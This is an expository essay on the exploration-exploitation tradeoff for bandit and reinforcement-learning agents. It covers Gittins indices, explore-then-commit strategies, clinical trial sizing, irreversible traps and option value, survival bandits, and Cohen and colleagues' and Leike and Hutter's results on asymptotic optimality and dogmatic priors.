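The *Gittins index* of an action is the highest fixed charge per use at which it would still be worthwhile for the agent to start using the action, if it could stop whenever it liked. The index is at least as high as the action's expected payoff, since the agent can keep a good action and drop a bad one. Gittins proved that if the task goes on forever with geometric discounting, the agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest index. *Bandit theory part I* (2016), an introduction to the subject, points out that the theorem also needs the strong assumption that the agent learns nothing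 about one action from trying another.

The index can also be defined for a fixed horizon. For one unfamiliar action with a uniform prior, its values are the break-even values above, which are 0.500, 0.556, 0.591 and 0.616 with one, two, three and four repetitions left. The action's expected rate is 0.5 in each case, so the bonus for what the agent might learn shrinks from 0.116 with four repetitions left to 0 with one left. When the only alternative has a known payoff, the agent can make the best choice at every repetition by comparing the index with that payoff. Lattimore attributes this result to Bradt, Johnson and Karlin.

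With two unfamiliar actions and a fixed horizon, choosing the action with the highest index can be a mistake. Lattimore gives a counterexample with only two repetitions left. The agent estimates the first action's average payoff at 0, with a variance of 1, and the second's at 0.1, with a variance of 1/2. Each payoff also contains random noise with a variance of 1. The index is 0.195 for the first action and 0.213 for the second, so an agent following the index rule would start with the second. But starting with the first gives a higher expected total payoff, 0.335 against 0.318.

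The mistake arises because an action loses value while it goes unused. If the agent starts with the second action, only one repetition remains for the first, and its index drops from 0.195 to 0. Under endless geometric discounting, an unused action keeps the same index however long the agent waits. Lattimore cites Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt's 1985 book on bandit problems for the general result that the index strategy is guaranteed to be optimal only under geometric discounting.

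In practice, the index strategy may lose little compared with the optimal one. In Lattimore's experiments with two actions and short horizons, the two behaved almost identically. He could compute the index for horizons of around 10,000. He also compared it with the popular *upper confidence bound* rule, which adds a bonus to each action's average payoff so far. That bonus grows with the time elapsed and shrinks each time the agent uses the action, so it doesn't disappear near the end. In Jacko's calculations, the usual versions of this rule had five to ten times the regret of the exact solution, and a version with a much smaller bonus had about twice the regret of the exact solution.

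Both the index and backward induction start from a prior, and a bad prior can do lasting harm. Lattimore contrasts this with forecasting, where new data soon correct a poor starting guess. A bandit agent sees data only from the actions it chooses, so if its prior is too pessimistic about an action, it may never try that action enough to correct the prior. Even with a reasonable prior, the exact solution is best only on average over that prior. Jacko found that when the true success rates were 0.1 and 0.3, the knowledge gradient did better than the exact solution computed from uniform priors.

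### Exploring first and committing afterwards

An agent can avoid most of this calculation with an *explore-then-commit* strategy. It first uses the actions equally often, then uses the one with the better average for all the remaining repetitions. If the first phase is too short, the agent often commits to the wrong action, and if it is too long, the agent uses the worse action more than it needs to.

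In an invented example, 100 repetitions remain, the average payoffs of two actions differ by 0.5, and the noise in each payoff has a variance of 1. If the agent tries each action 5 times, it has a 21% chance of then picking the worse one, and its expected regret is 12.2. With 25 tries each, the chance of error falls to 4%, but expected regret rises to 13.5 because those tries alone add 12.5. Expected regret is lowest, at 10.2, with about 12 tries each. The agent could calculate this number of tries only if it knew the difference of 0.5 in advance.

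The agent could instead use the payoffs it has seen to decide when to end the first phase. This helps, but Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, prove that for two actions with normally distributed payoffs, a strategy with separate phases is still worse than the best one, whether or not the agent knows how much the average payoffs differ. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates their limits for strategies with separate phases. If the average payoffs differ by Δ and the noise has a variance of 1, the regret over a long horizon is at least about (1/Δ) × log N for an agent that knows Δ, and (4/Δ) × log N for one that doesn't and has to do well whatever Δ is. In the second case, Lai and Robbins's general limit from 1985, which also covers strategies without separate phases, is (2/Δ) × log N. Keeping the phases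 separate therefore doubles the smallest achievable regret for an agent that doesn't know Δ when N is large.

An explore-then-commit agent keeps dividing its choices equally even after the evidence favours one action, and it can't correct a mistake after committing. Jacko tested a two-phase strategy that avoids both problems. In the first phase, which lasts about 2√N repetitions, the agent uses whichever action has failed less often. After that it uses whichever action currently looks better, so it can still switch. This simple strategy did about as well as the upper confidence bound rule with the smaller bonus.

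### How many patients should a trial include?

A clinical trial is an explore-then-commit problem with patients as the repetitions. Doctors divide the first n patients between two treatments and then give everyone else the one that did better. The *patient horizon* is the total number of patients whose treatment depends on the decision, including those in the trial. Colton's *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments* (1963) fixes this number at N and counts only the harm of giving patients the worse treatment. Anscombe's *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963) studies how to plan a trial when doctors have an ethical duty not to continue an inferior treatment unnecessarily. According to *Anscombe's Model Revisited* (2017), the doctors in his model look for the best rule for when to stop the trial and which treatment to give the remaining patients.

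The usual method for choosing the size of a large trial does not take N into account. As *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* explains, statisticians usually choose a size that keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% and gives an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size. This method gives the same size for a common disease as for a rare one, even if the rare disease has too few patients for such a trial.

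Jacko cites a 2003 paper by Cheng, Su and Berry that gives a different rule. When the trial divides patients equally between treatments, the best trial size for a finite N is proportional to the square root of N. If doctors consider every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for each treatment, the best size approaches √(2N) as N grows.

A rough calculation confirms this. Two success rates drawn at random differ by 1/3 on average, and half of the trial's patients get the worse treatment, so the trial costs about n/6 successes. Afterwards, a wrong choice is likely only if the two rates are within about 1/√n of each other. The chance of drawing rates that close is itself roughly 1/√n, and a wrong choice then costs each later patient roughly 1/√n. The expected loss per later patient is therefore proportional to 1/n, and the exact calculation gives about 1/(3n). The total loss is then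 about

n/6 + N/(3n),

which is smallest when n² = 2N. With 5,000 patients, the best trial has about 100 of them and costs roughly 17 successes during the trial and 16 afterwards. A trial of 1,000 would cut the later loss to about 1, but it would cost 167 successes during the trial.

The rule assumes that the two treatments might be almost equally good. If doctors knew that the success rates differed by at least 20 percentage points, the chance of a wrong choice would fall exponentially with n, and the best trial size would grow only with the logarithm of N. The rule also assumes that doctors know N, care equally about every patient, and see the trial's results before treating anyone else. If a better drug replaces both treatments after two years, N is much smaller than the number of people who will ever have the disease.

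The best length for a trial also depends on how it assigns patients. Jacko describes a 1969 proposal by Marvin Zelen in which each patient gets the same treatment as the last one if it succeeded, and the other treatment if it failed. More of the trial's patients then get the better treatment, so a longer trial does less harm. Zelen found that a trial of about N/3 patients was nearly optimal, which for 5,000 patients is about 1,700 instead of 100.

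Doctors can also stop a trial when the evidence is clear instead of fixing n in advance. *Sequential medical trials* (Lai, Levin and colleagues, 1980) compared three rules for when to stop. They did about equally well, and all were markedly better than any trial of fixed size. *Sequential Analysis of Comparative Clinical Trials* (Begg and Mehta, 1979) found that with such a rule, the patient horizon N affected the length of the trial less than earlier work had suggested. This makes sense because a large difference between treatments shows up early whatever N is. A mistaken estimate of N is therefore less damaging.

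### From single actions to whole plans

The best way to spread exploration can be computed exactly for more repetitions than many researchers assume. Jacko lists published claims that this is intractable beyond about 100 repetitions, then does it for two unfamiliar success-or-failure actions on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. He could store the best choice for every possible state for up to 1,440 repetitions. If he needed only the first choice, he could reach 4,440, although computing it for about 4,000 repetitions took a few days.

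The difficulty grows quickly with the number of actions, since the agent must count successes and failures for each one. Over 100 repetitions, there are 5,151 possible sets of counts for one unfamiliar action, about 4.6 million for two, and about 1.7 billion for three.

Plans with several steps are harder again. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the agent's present state and action determine the probabilities of its next state and reward. If the agent doesn't know these probabilities, it can add its beliefs about them to the state, as in the bandit problem. The result is a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. Let x be the agent's situation, b its beliefs and n the number of steps left. Then

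V(n; x, b) = the largest, over all actions, of the expected value of [reward + V(n − 1; x′, b′)],

where x′ and b′ are the agent's situation and beliefs after the step. An action now changes where the agent is as well as what it knows. A delivery robot that tries a side road may learn that the road is clear, but it also ends up on the other side of town.

This recursion gives the best policy for the agent's prior, including when to explore within a repetition. It also accounts for the steps that plans share, so one observation can change the value of many plans. But the number of cases grows quickly with the number of steps. If the robot has 4 actions at each step and each could lead to any of 10 places, 20 steps allow about 10³² sequences of actions and outcomes. Many of these leave the robot in the same place with the same beliefs, but far too many distinct cases remain for any computer.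 In practice, agents approximate the recursion, for example by looking only a few steps ahead or by calculating values for a sample of states and estimating the rest.

The recursion doesn't assume that the agent can return to its old plan. If an action might lead into a trap, the recursion weights the low payoffs there by their probability under the agent's prior.

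## What changes when a probe cannot be undone?

Suppose the unfamiliar plan in the invented example might be a trap. With probability q, it yields 0 now and in every later repetition, because the agent can't return to the known plan. Otherwise it yields 14 or 6 with the same probabilities as before, and the known plan still yields 10. The agent knows q. This assumption is generous because an agent often has no reliable estimate of the probability of a danger it has never encountered.

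### The break-even rule with a trap

If there is no trap, an agent that probes gets 8.4 on average in the present repetition and 11.2 in each later one, or 11.2N − 2.8 in total. If there is a trap, it gets nothing. The known plan yields 10N. Probing is therefore better when

(1 − q) × (11.2N − 2.8) > 10N,

which is the same as

N × (1.2 − 11.2q) > 2.8 × (1 − q).

| Probability of a trap (q) | Break-even horizon |
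|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 9 |
| 0.09 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.105 | 105 |
| 3/28 (about 0.107) or more | none |

Without a trap, the agent expects to gain 1.2 per later repetition. With a trap, it loses 11.2 per repetition relative to that expectation, which is the 10 it was already getting plus the 1.2 it expected to add. The expected gain per later repetition therefore falls to zero when q, the probability of a trap, is 1.2/11.2, or 3/28. At or above that value, no horizon is long enough to justify the probe, and above it, more repetitions make the probe worse. At q = 0.2, probing loses 5.4 on average compared with the known plan when three repetitions remain, and 106 when a hundred remain. Without the trap, a longer horizon always strengthened the case for probing, but the loss from a trap grows with N just as the gain does.

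A one-off loss only changes the break-even horizon. Suppose the bad case still has a probability of 0.2 and a payoff of 0, but the agent can return to the known plan at the next repetition. The break-even horizon is then 5. If that payoff were −1,000, the horizon would rise to 213, but a long enough task would still justify the probe.

How much risk the agent should accept also depends on how good the known plan is. If the known plan yielded 100 and the unfamiliar one either 104 or 96, the agent would still gain or lose 4 from an ordinary outcome, but it would lose far more from a trap. The largest acceptable q, however long the task, would then fall from 10.7% to about 1.2%.

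In this example, the plan either is a trap or isn't, so an agent that survives the first use is safe from then on. Other dangers return with every use, like falling rocks on a mountain road. Suppose a risky plan pays 14, but each use has a 10% chance of paying 0 and ending the job. If V is the total payoff the agent can expect from later repetitions, the risky plan is better when 0.9 × (14 + V) is greater than 10 + V, that is, when V is below 26. Working backward from the last repetition shows that the agent should use the risky plan only for the last three repetitions, when it has less future payoff to lose, and the known plan before then.

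That result assumes that a working robot is worth nothing to its owner after the last trip. If it were worth 30, V would never fall below 26, and the robot should never take the risky road.

### When information will arrive anyway

Economists took up irreversible choices in the 1970s, when they studied the development of natural land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered an owner who can develop a tract now or later but can never restore it, and who will learn more about the consequences over time. Claude Henry published a paper on the same problem that year.

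In an invented example, developing the tract yields 1 now. In the next period it will yield either 10, with probability 0.6, or −10, with probability 0.4, and the owner will know which before that period begins. Developing now is worth 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 on average. An owner who forgets the coming information will value waiting at only 2, the average result of developing next period, and so develop now. But an owner who waits can develop only if the news is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, twice the value of developing now.

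The difference between 6 and 2 is the *option value* of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E is the expected value and both choices concern the second period. The first term is what the owner expects from choosing after the news, and the second is what it expects from choosing before. Like the value of any free observation, the difference is never negative. The argument doesn't need an owner who dislikes risk. It does need both a chance to learn and the freedom to postpone, since news is useless to an owner who has already built, and postponing gains nothing if no news comes. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same as the value that investment theorists give to the option of postponing a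 factory.

Developing at once can be the better choice even when the option value is positive. If developing the tract yielded 5 now instead of 1, developing at once would be worth 7, more than the 6 from waiting. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that the option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, say he confused it with the whole advantage of preservation over development, which can be negative.

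The rule that an agent should probe at once or not at all changes when information will arrive without a probe. Suppose ten repetitions remain, q is 0.05, and an inspector will report after the present repetition whether the unfamiliar plan is a trap. Probing now gains an average of 3.74 over the known plan, while waiting for the report and probing only if it is favourable gains 7.6. The agent should be willing to wait up to four repetitions for such a report. Even at q = 0.2, where it should never probe without a report, waiting one repetition for the report gains 6.4.

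### When only acting gives the information

In the original invented example, nobody sends a report, and the agent learns about the unfamiliar plan only by using it. In 1984, Freeman and, independently, Miller and Lad (in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*) raised this case for land development. Fisher and Hanemann call it *dependent learning* and concede that if developing is the only way to find out what development does, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development.

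How much of a tract to develop depends on how much development it takes to learn what the owner needs to know. Freeman assumed that any amount, however small, reveals everything. In the example of the tract that yields 1 now, developing a tenth of it would then be worth 5.7 on average, because the owner would develop the rest only if the results were good. Developing all of it is still worth 3, and leaving it alone, with no information to come, is worth 2. So the owner should take the smallest irreversible step that gives the information. If a small step teaches less than a larger one, it may be best to develop more than the minimum but less than the whole tract.

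Fisher and Hanemann doubt that dependent learning is the usual case for land. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast. But the main uncertainty is more often about what development would destroy, such as plants with medicinal uses, and biologists can study the plants without building anything.

The same division applies to a robot considering a shortcut across a frozen pond. It can learn something about the danger by measuring the ice near the bank, without committing to cross, but it may have to cross to find out how much time the shortcut saves. Before applying the break-even rule with a trap, the agent should therefore check whether it can learn q more safely than by probing. Option value favours waiting only for the uncertainty that something other than the probe will resolve.

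### Running out of budget

An agent can also fail permanently through a run of ordinary losses. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2024) study a bandit agent that starts with a budget B and adds each payoff to it. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If the budget falls to zero or below, which they call *ruin*, the agent must stop. It tries to maximise its expected total payoff up to ruin or the last repetition, whichever comes first. One intended application is a medical trial in which an ethics committee decides in advance how much harm to patients would end the trial.

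Ruin carries no penalty of its own here. It is costly because the agent loses the payoffs it would have earned afterwards.

In an ordinary bandit problem, the regret of a good strategy grows only with the logarithm of N. Riou and colleagues prove that no strategy can do comparably well when ruin is possible. For any strategy, there is some set of actions on which another strategy would do better by an amount proportional to N. This is because an agent may go broke before it learns which action would have kept it going, and if that happens early, it misses nearly the whole task. They therefore look for a *Pareto-optimal* strategy, one that no other strategy can beat on some sets of actions without doing worse on others.

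An earlier version of the paper, *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), includes a simulation with a budget of 9, a horizon of 20,000 and three actions. The first wins 1 with probability 0.5 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, for an average payoff of 0.1. The second wins 1 with probability 0.1 and loses 1 with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.05. The third loses on average. If an agent uses only one action, and that action wins more often than it loses, the chance of ever going broke is the action's loss probability divided by its win probability, raised to the power of the budget. That chance is 0.8⁹, or 13%, for the first action and 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, for the second, so the action with the highest average payoff is not the safest.

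An agent that doesn't know which action is which can divide its budget among them and drop each action once it has lost 3. It goes broke only if all three use up their shares, which has probability 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. The paper proves that this kind of rule is Pareto-optimal for the chance of ruin. However, the rule isn't Pareto-optimal for payoff, because the agent may permanently abandon the best action after a few unlucky early losses.

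The remedy is for the agent to exploit whatever seems to work until its budget has grown far beyond its starting value (in the simulation, from 9 to more than 810). It then restarts its exploration, allowing each action much larger losses, before exploiting again. The paper proves that this strategy is Pareto-optimal for payoff when the restart point is chosen suitably, which answers a question Perotto and colleagues posed in 2019.

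In 200 simulated runs, the strategy with restarts went broke 4.5% of the time and the one without restarts 5.5%, but a difference of two runs means little. The standard upper confidence bound rule went broke in 10% of runs. A version of Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, went broke in 30%. Methods that work well when every loss is recoverable can therefore be dangerous on a small budget.

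Knowing the horizon helps the agent, because it can't run out of budget once its budget is greater than the number of repetitions left. With a budget of 9 and 8 repetitions left, it can try any action, though it has little time to use what it learns. Exploration is more useful early in the task, but also more dangerous. The guarantees apply to very long tasks with small starting budgets, so an agent can't use them to decide what to do with ten repetitions left. For a short task, it could use backward induction with the budget as part of the state.

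A shrinking budget gives the agent warning, unlike a trap. No single payoff is below −1, so an agent with a budget of 9 can get eight bad results in a row and still switch to a different action.

### Testing for an unknown threshold

Some dangers begin at an unknown point on a scale. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, gives the example of a freshwater reservoir that saltwater will permanently ruin if people draw the water too low. People don't know how low that is, and they know from past use only that the current level of use, s, is safe.

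If the agent raises its use to a new level and nothing happens, it learns that the threshold is higher, but not how close it is. Diekert proves that the best policy for a single user is either to take one step immediately or to take none, and never to test again.

To see why, suppose the agent would eventually settle at a higher level x. The chance that the threshold lies between s and x is the same whether the agent gets there in one step or ten. Small steps give no warning, and they delay the higher payoff. Once the agent has reached x safely, it has no reason to go on. It had already judged the risk beyond x not worth taking, and surviving to x doesn't make going further any safer.

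The better the level it already has, the smaller the step it should take, since it has less to gain and more to lose. In one of Diekert's examples, the payoff is the square root of the amount used and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agent values each repetition at b times the one before, the best step is

(1 − (1 + 2b) × s) / (3b),

or no step if this is negative. With b = 0.8 and s = 0.2, the agent should double its use to 0.4, with a 25% chance of ruining the reservoir. From s = 0.385 upwards it should stay where it is.

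A more patient agent takes a smaller step. Raising b from 0.8 to 0.95 in effect raises the number of repetitions the agent expects after the present one from four to nineteen. With b = 0.95, an agent at s = 0.2 should go only to about 0.35, with an 18% chance of disaster. A longer expected task reduces exploration here, whereas it increased exploration when losses were recoverable.

Diekert's agent has no fixed last repetition. With exactly N repetitions, the answer depends on whether the agent still collects its present payoff when it crosses the threshold. Suppose it doesn't. Then, as long as its use never falls, its expected total payoff is the sum, over the repetitions, of

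(probability that the threshold is above the level used) × (payoff at that level).

The same level maximizes every term, so the agent should choose it in the first repetition and stay there, whatever N is. In the square-root example that level is 1/3, unless the agent already knows a higher level is safe. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) reports a similar result for an online platform whose user leaves for good if the platform exceeds an unknown fixed limit. The best policy is to keep one constant level, which doesn't depend on how heavily the platform discounts the future.

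In Diekert's main model, by contrast, the agent still collects its payoff for the repetition in which it crosses the threshold. If it knew that a repetition was the last, it would have no future payoffs to lose, and it would take everything unless it placed some terminal value on the reservoir. So "never test again" can fail at the end of a task.

The one-step result also depends on several features of the danger:

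- **The damage is the same however far the agent oversteps.** If the damage grows fast enough with the distance past the threshold, several smaller steps can be better.
- **The agent can take a step of any size.** If something limits the size of each step, it may need several to reach the level it wants. Lemoine and Traeger's model of climate policy has both growing damage and a limit of this kind, and there learning takes many periods.
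- **The agent learns nothing except by crossing or not crossing.** Diekert's proof rules out warning signs and news from elsewhere, and he leaves early warnings to future work.
- **The threshold stays put.** *Learning with Abandonment* also considers limits that vary from one occasion to the next. If they vary independently, a constant level is again best, though a different one. With a mixture of fixed and random parts, a constant level is still close to the best when the random part is small or large enough.

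A delay before the disaster appears doesn't let the agent test safely in small steps. Saltwater may take years to reach the wells, but the agent learns that it has gone too far only when the damage shows. The delay will usually change the agent's best single step, because a later disaster counts for less.

Something other than the agent's own actions may also push the system towards the threshold. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) adds random changes in the reserves of a resource. The agent learns something new only when the reserves reach a new low, but a dry year can cause that even if the agent hasn't chosen to experiment. Other users can also cause a new low. If ten people share Diekert's reservoir with b = 0.8 and s = 0.2, each gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the risk. Acting separately, they take everything, whereas a single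 owner would have stopped at 0.4.

### Is expected value the right rule when a loss is final?

All these calculations maximise expected payoff. Riou and colleagues do the same, so in their problem ruin matters only because of the lost payoffs. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead treats survival as a second aim and lets a designer choose how strongly the agent should avoid ruin.

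The case for expected value is that it already accounts for finality. In the break-even rule, a trapped agent loses every later repetition, which is why probing is not worthwhile at any horizon when q exceeds 3/28. An extra penalty would count the same loss twice. Expected value also suits an owner with many agents. If 1,000 robots each have ten repetitions left and face independent 5% risks of a trap, probing with all of them would yield about 103,700 in total, compared with 100,000 from the known plan, even though around 50 robots would be lost.

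A single robot with no replacement, however, gains 3.7% on average and has a 5% chance of earning nothing. Someone who depends on that robot for a living could reasonably refuse the gamble. Defenders of expected value can answer that the payoffs were wrong. If a loss of 100 units understates how bad it is to lose everything, the agent should maximise expected *utility*, a number that measures how much each outcome matters. That answer is sound, but the designer still has the harder task of deciding how bad a final loss is.

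Maximizing expected value works worst when gains compound. For example, an agent might repeatedly be offered a bet that doubles its wealth with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes all of it. Each bet raises its expected wealth by 20%, so to maximize expected value it must bet every time. After 20 bets, its expected wealth is 38 times what it started with, but its chance of having anything left is about 1 in 27,000. The average comes entirely from that small chance of being about a million times richer. This can't happen in the example with the two plans, where the agent can gain at most 4 per repetition.

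Putting survival above everything else fails too. In the simulation with three actions, an agent that knew the odds and cared only about survival would always use the second action and earn about 1,000. Always using the first would earn about 1,730 on average, with a 13% chance of ruin. Using the second action until the budget reached 50 and the first from then on would earn roughly 1,950 on average, and the chance of ruin would stay at about 0.2%. An agent that maximises expected payoff over a long task is therefore cautious at the start anyway, because early ruin would lose it so many later payoffs. An agent that refused every risk of ruin could not act at all, since all three actions carry some.

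A limit on the chance of ruin is a workable compromise when nobody can say how much weight to give an irreversible loss. But the limit has to cover the whole task, because an agent that accepts a 1% risk for each of 50 separate probes has a 39% chance of ending in a trap.

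## Can an agent find the fatal actions by trial?

The break-even rule with a trap assumed that the agent knows q, the probability that the unfamiliar plan is a trap. An agent without a reliable value for q could try the plan to find out whether it is a trap, but it needs q to decide whether to try the plan.

### Two worlds that look alike

Suppose the known plan yields 10, as before, and there is one action the agent has never tried. That action might yield 14 every time, or it might be a trap that leaves the agent with 0 from then on. An agent that keeps to the known plan sees the same thing in both cases, so it can't behave differently in them until it has tried the action.

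An agent that never tries the action has a regret of 4N in the good world, and one that tries it at once has a regret of 10N in the bad world. Each repetition of delay adds 4 to the regret in the good world and subtracts 10 from the regret in the bad one. The agent can limit the worst case by trying the action at the start with probability 2/7 and otherwise never trying it. Its expected regret is then about 2.9N in both worlds, and no other rule has a lower worst case. Regret per repetition therefore stays at about 2.9 however long the task is, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem a good agent's regret per repetition shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

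*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a starker version, taken from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. One action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments. The work concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps.

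A cleverer agent would do no better, because it would also have no observations to reason from. It needs information from another source, such as a warning sign beside the pond or a well-founded prior.

### What the usual guarantees assume

Many learning algorithms have a proof that their regret grows slowly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that most of these algorithms essentially try every behaviour, and that the proofs work because they assume catastrophe is impossible. Some proofs assume that no action has irreversible effects, and others that somebody resets the agent at the start of each episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* adds that some proofs rely instead on a standard so lenient that a trapped agent meets it perfectly.

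Some work does allow for catastrophe but gives the agent the missing information in advance. The agent may know exactly which actions are catastrophic, or it may start with a fully safe policy and get periodic resets.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) states a *recoverability* assumption. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one has prospects that differ from those of an agent that followed the best policy throughout by an amount that shrinks to zero as time goes on. This is a strong assumption for an agent that always looks the same short distance ahead, because the environment must let it recover faster and faster, not just eventually.

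Low regret per step is also a poor measure of safety. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent can meet the usual standard while making any number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. For example, suppose the chance of a fatal accident is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The risk per step falls toward zero, but the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), so the agent almost certainly dies eventually.

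### The agent that must try everything

Instead of low regret, an agent could pursue the weaker goal of eventually doing as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen and colleagues prove that even pursuing this goal is dangerous.

The *value* of an agent's policy is its expected future reward, with later steps usually counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment (roughly, one that a computer program could simulate), the gap between its value and the best value available from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1. An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. Suppose one lever gives a reward with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the worse lever must fall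 to zero, while a weakly optimal agent may keep choosing it occasionally forever, as long as the share of its choices that go to that lever shrinks to zero.

The theorem also needs a *No Heaven assumption*, that in the true environment no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't reach a state where nearly every reward is close to the maximum from then on.

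Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause it or reach a point after which it is *inaccessible*. An event stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and in that situation a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often:

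1. Suppose a robot keeps having the chance to press a red button but presses it only five times, ever.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is the maximum. A program could simulate this world if it could simulate the real one, so the robot has to do well there too.
3. The robot never makes a sixth press, so its experience is the same in both worlds, and it behaves the same way in both.
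4. In the second world it could have a value of 1 by pressing once more. Its actual value stays clear of 1, because the No Heaven assumption holds in the real world and its rewards are the same in both.
5. The gap therefore never closes in the second world, and the robot is not asymptotically optimal after all.

The same argument works for any number of presses and for longer courses of action. If a course destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving j attempts is at most (1 − ε)^j, which approaches zero as j grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, in which either the event happens or opportunities for it stop making up a fixed share of the agent's time.

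### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the agent's destruction. It implies that the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, an outcome they call *incapacitation*. A person who could not come to harm by any course of action would have lost most ordinary abilities. Cohen and colleagues note that mental hospitals treat even pens as a possible means of self-harm.

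They leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. Being destroyed might mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

"Incapacitated" is an interpretation, though, and isn't part of the proof. Cohen and colleagues grant that it doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself and plays just as well without them. The robot would also lose very little if someone fenced off the only dangerous pond. The theorem is worrying when dangers are too many and too varied to fence off, which is the situation Cohen and colleagues have in mind for advanced agents.

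### What the theorem leaves open when N is small

An agent with ten repetitions left doesn't need to be asymptotically optimal. Asymptotic optimality concerns what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, so it doesn't restrict the first ten. The agent could use the known plan for all ten, and if the job ends there, it never has to catch up.

The theorem also does not determine when the disaster happens. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and each try is fatal with probability 0.01. Because the agent never stops trying the action, it would certainly die eventually. But it would make only about 14 tries on average in a million steps, and its chance of surviving that long is about 87%. Over ten steps, the chance is 97%.

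The two-worlds argument still holds when N is small, even for a single repetition. The agent can't tell an excellent action from a fatal one before trying it.

### The Bayesian reply

Asymptotic optimality is also demanding because the agent has to succeed in every computable environment, including one where pressing a button for the sixth time brings paradise for no reason. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

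An agent that maximises expected value under its prior can leave such possibilities untested. It explores when the likely gain is worth the risk, and it can stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. One always yields 0.5, and the other yields 0 before some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the date never coming, and it values reward at each step at 0.9 times reward at the step before. At the start, trying the uncertain action once and then keeping whichever action is better is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying that action, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying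 it.

When a task has a limited number of steps, an agent can do much better by giving up the search for the best action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a set of levers in which the first is nearly perfect and one of the others is perfect, but the agent doesn't know which. Suppose the first pays 0.99, one of 100 others pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that maximises expected value always uses the first lever and has a regret of 1. Thompson sampling, which looks for the perfect lever, has a regret of about 50.

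The Bayesian reply answers the theorem by dropping the requirement that led the agent into danger. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring, although they propose a different agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor. But a Bayesian agent's safety depends on its prior.

### Dogmatic priors

The standard theoretical model of a Bayesian agent is *AIXI*, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with a *universal prior*, which gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what Bayesian reasoning can achieve with unlimited computing power, including whether an agent that rules out no computable environment would eventually correct any mistake in its prior.

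Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent might not find the fatal actions by trial. For any computable policy, even a mediocre one, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that keeps the agent on it. They start from an ordinary universal prior and add a heavily weighted world in which everything looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates in that world, it gets a reward of 0 at every step from then on.

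While the agent follows the policy, the punishing world and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights. Suppose the weights are 10 to 1. The agent then gives the punishing world a probability of 91%, so it expects at most 0.091 from departing from the policy, even if it expects the maximum reward of 1 in every other world. It will stay with a policy that earns 0.3 forever, although some other action might earn 0.9. It will depart only if it expects the policy to earn no more than 0.091.

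The problem is worse for an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter prove that, for such an agent, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. A timid agent and a reckless one can therefore both be maximising expected value, under different priors. They also construct an *indifference prior*, under which all policies are equally good over a given lifetime.

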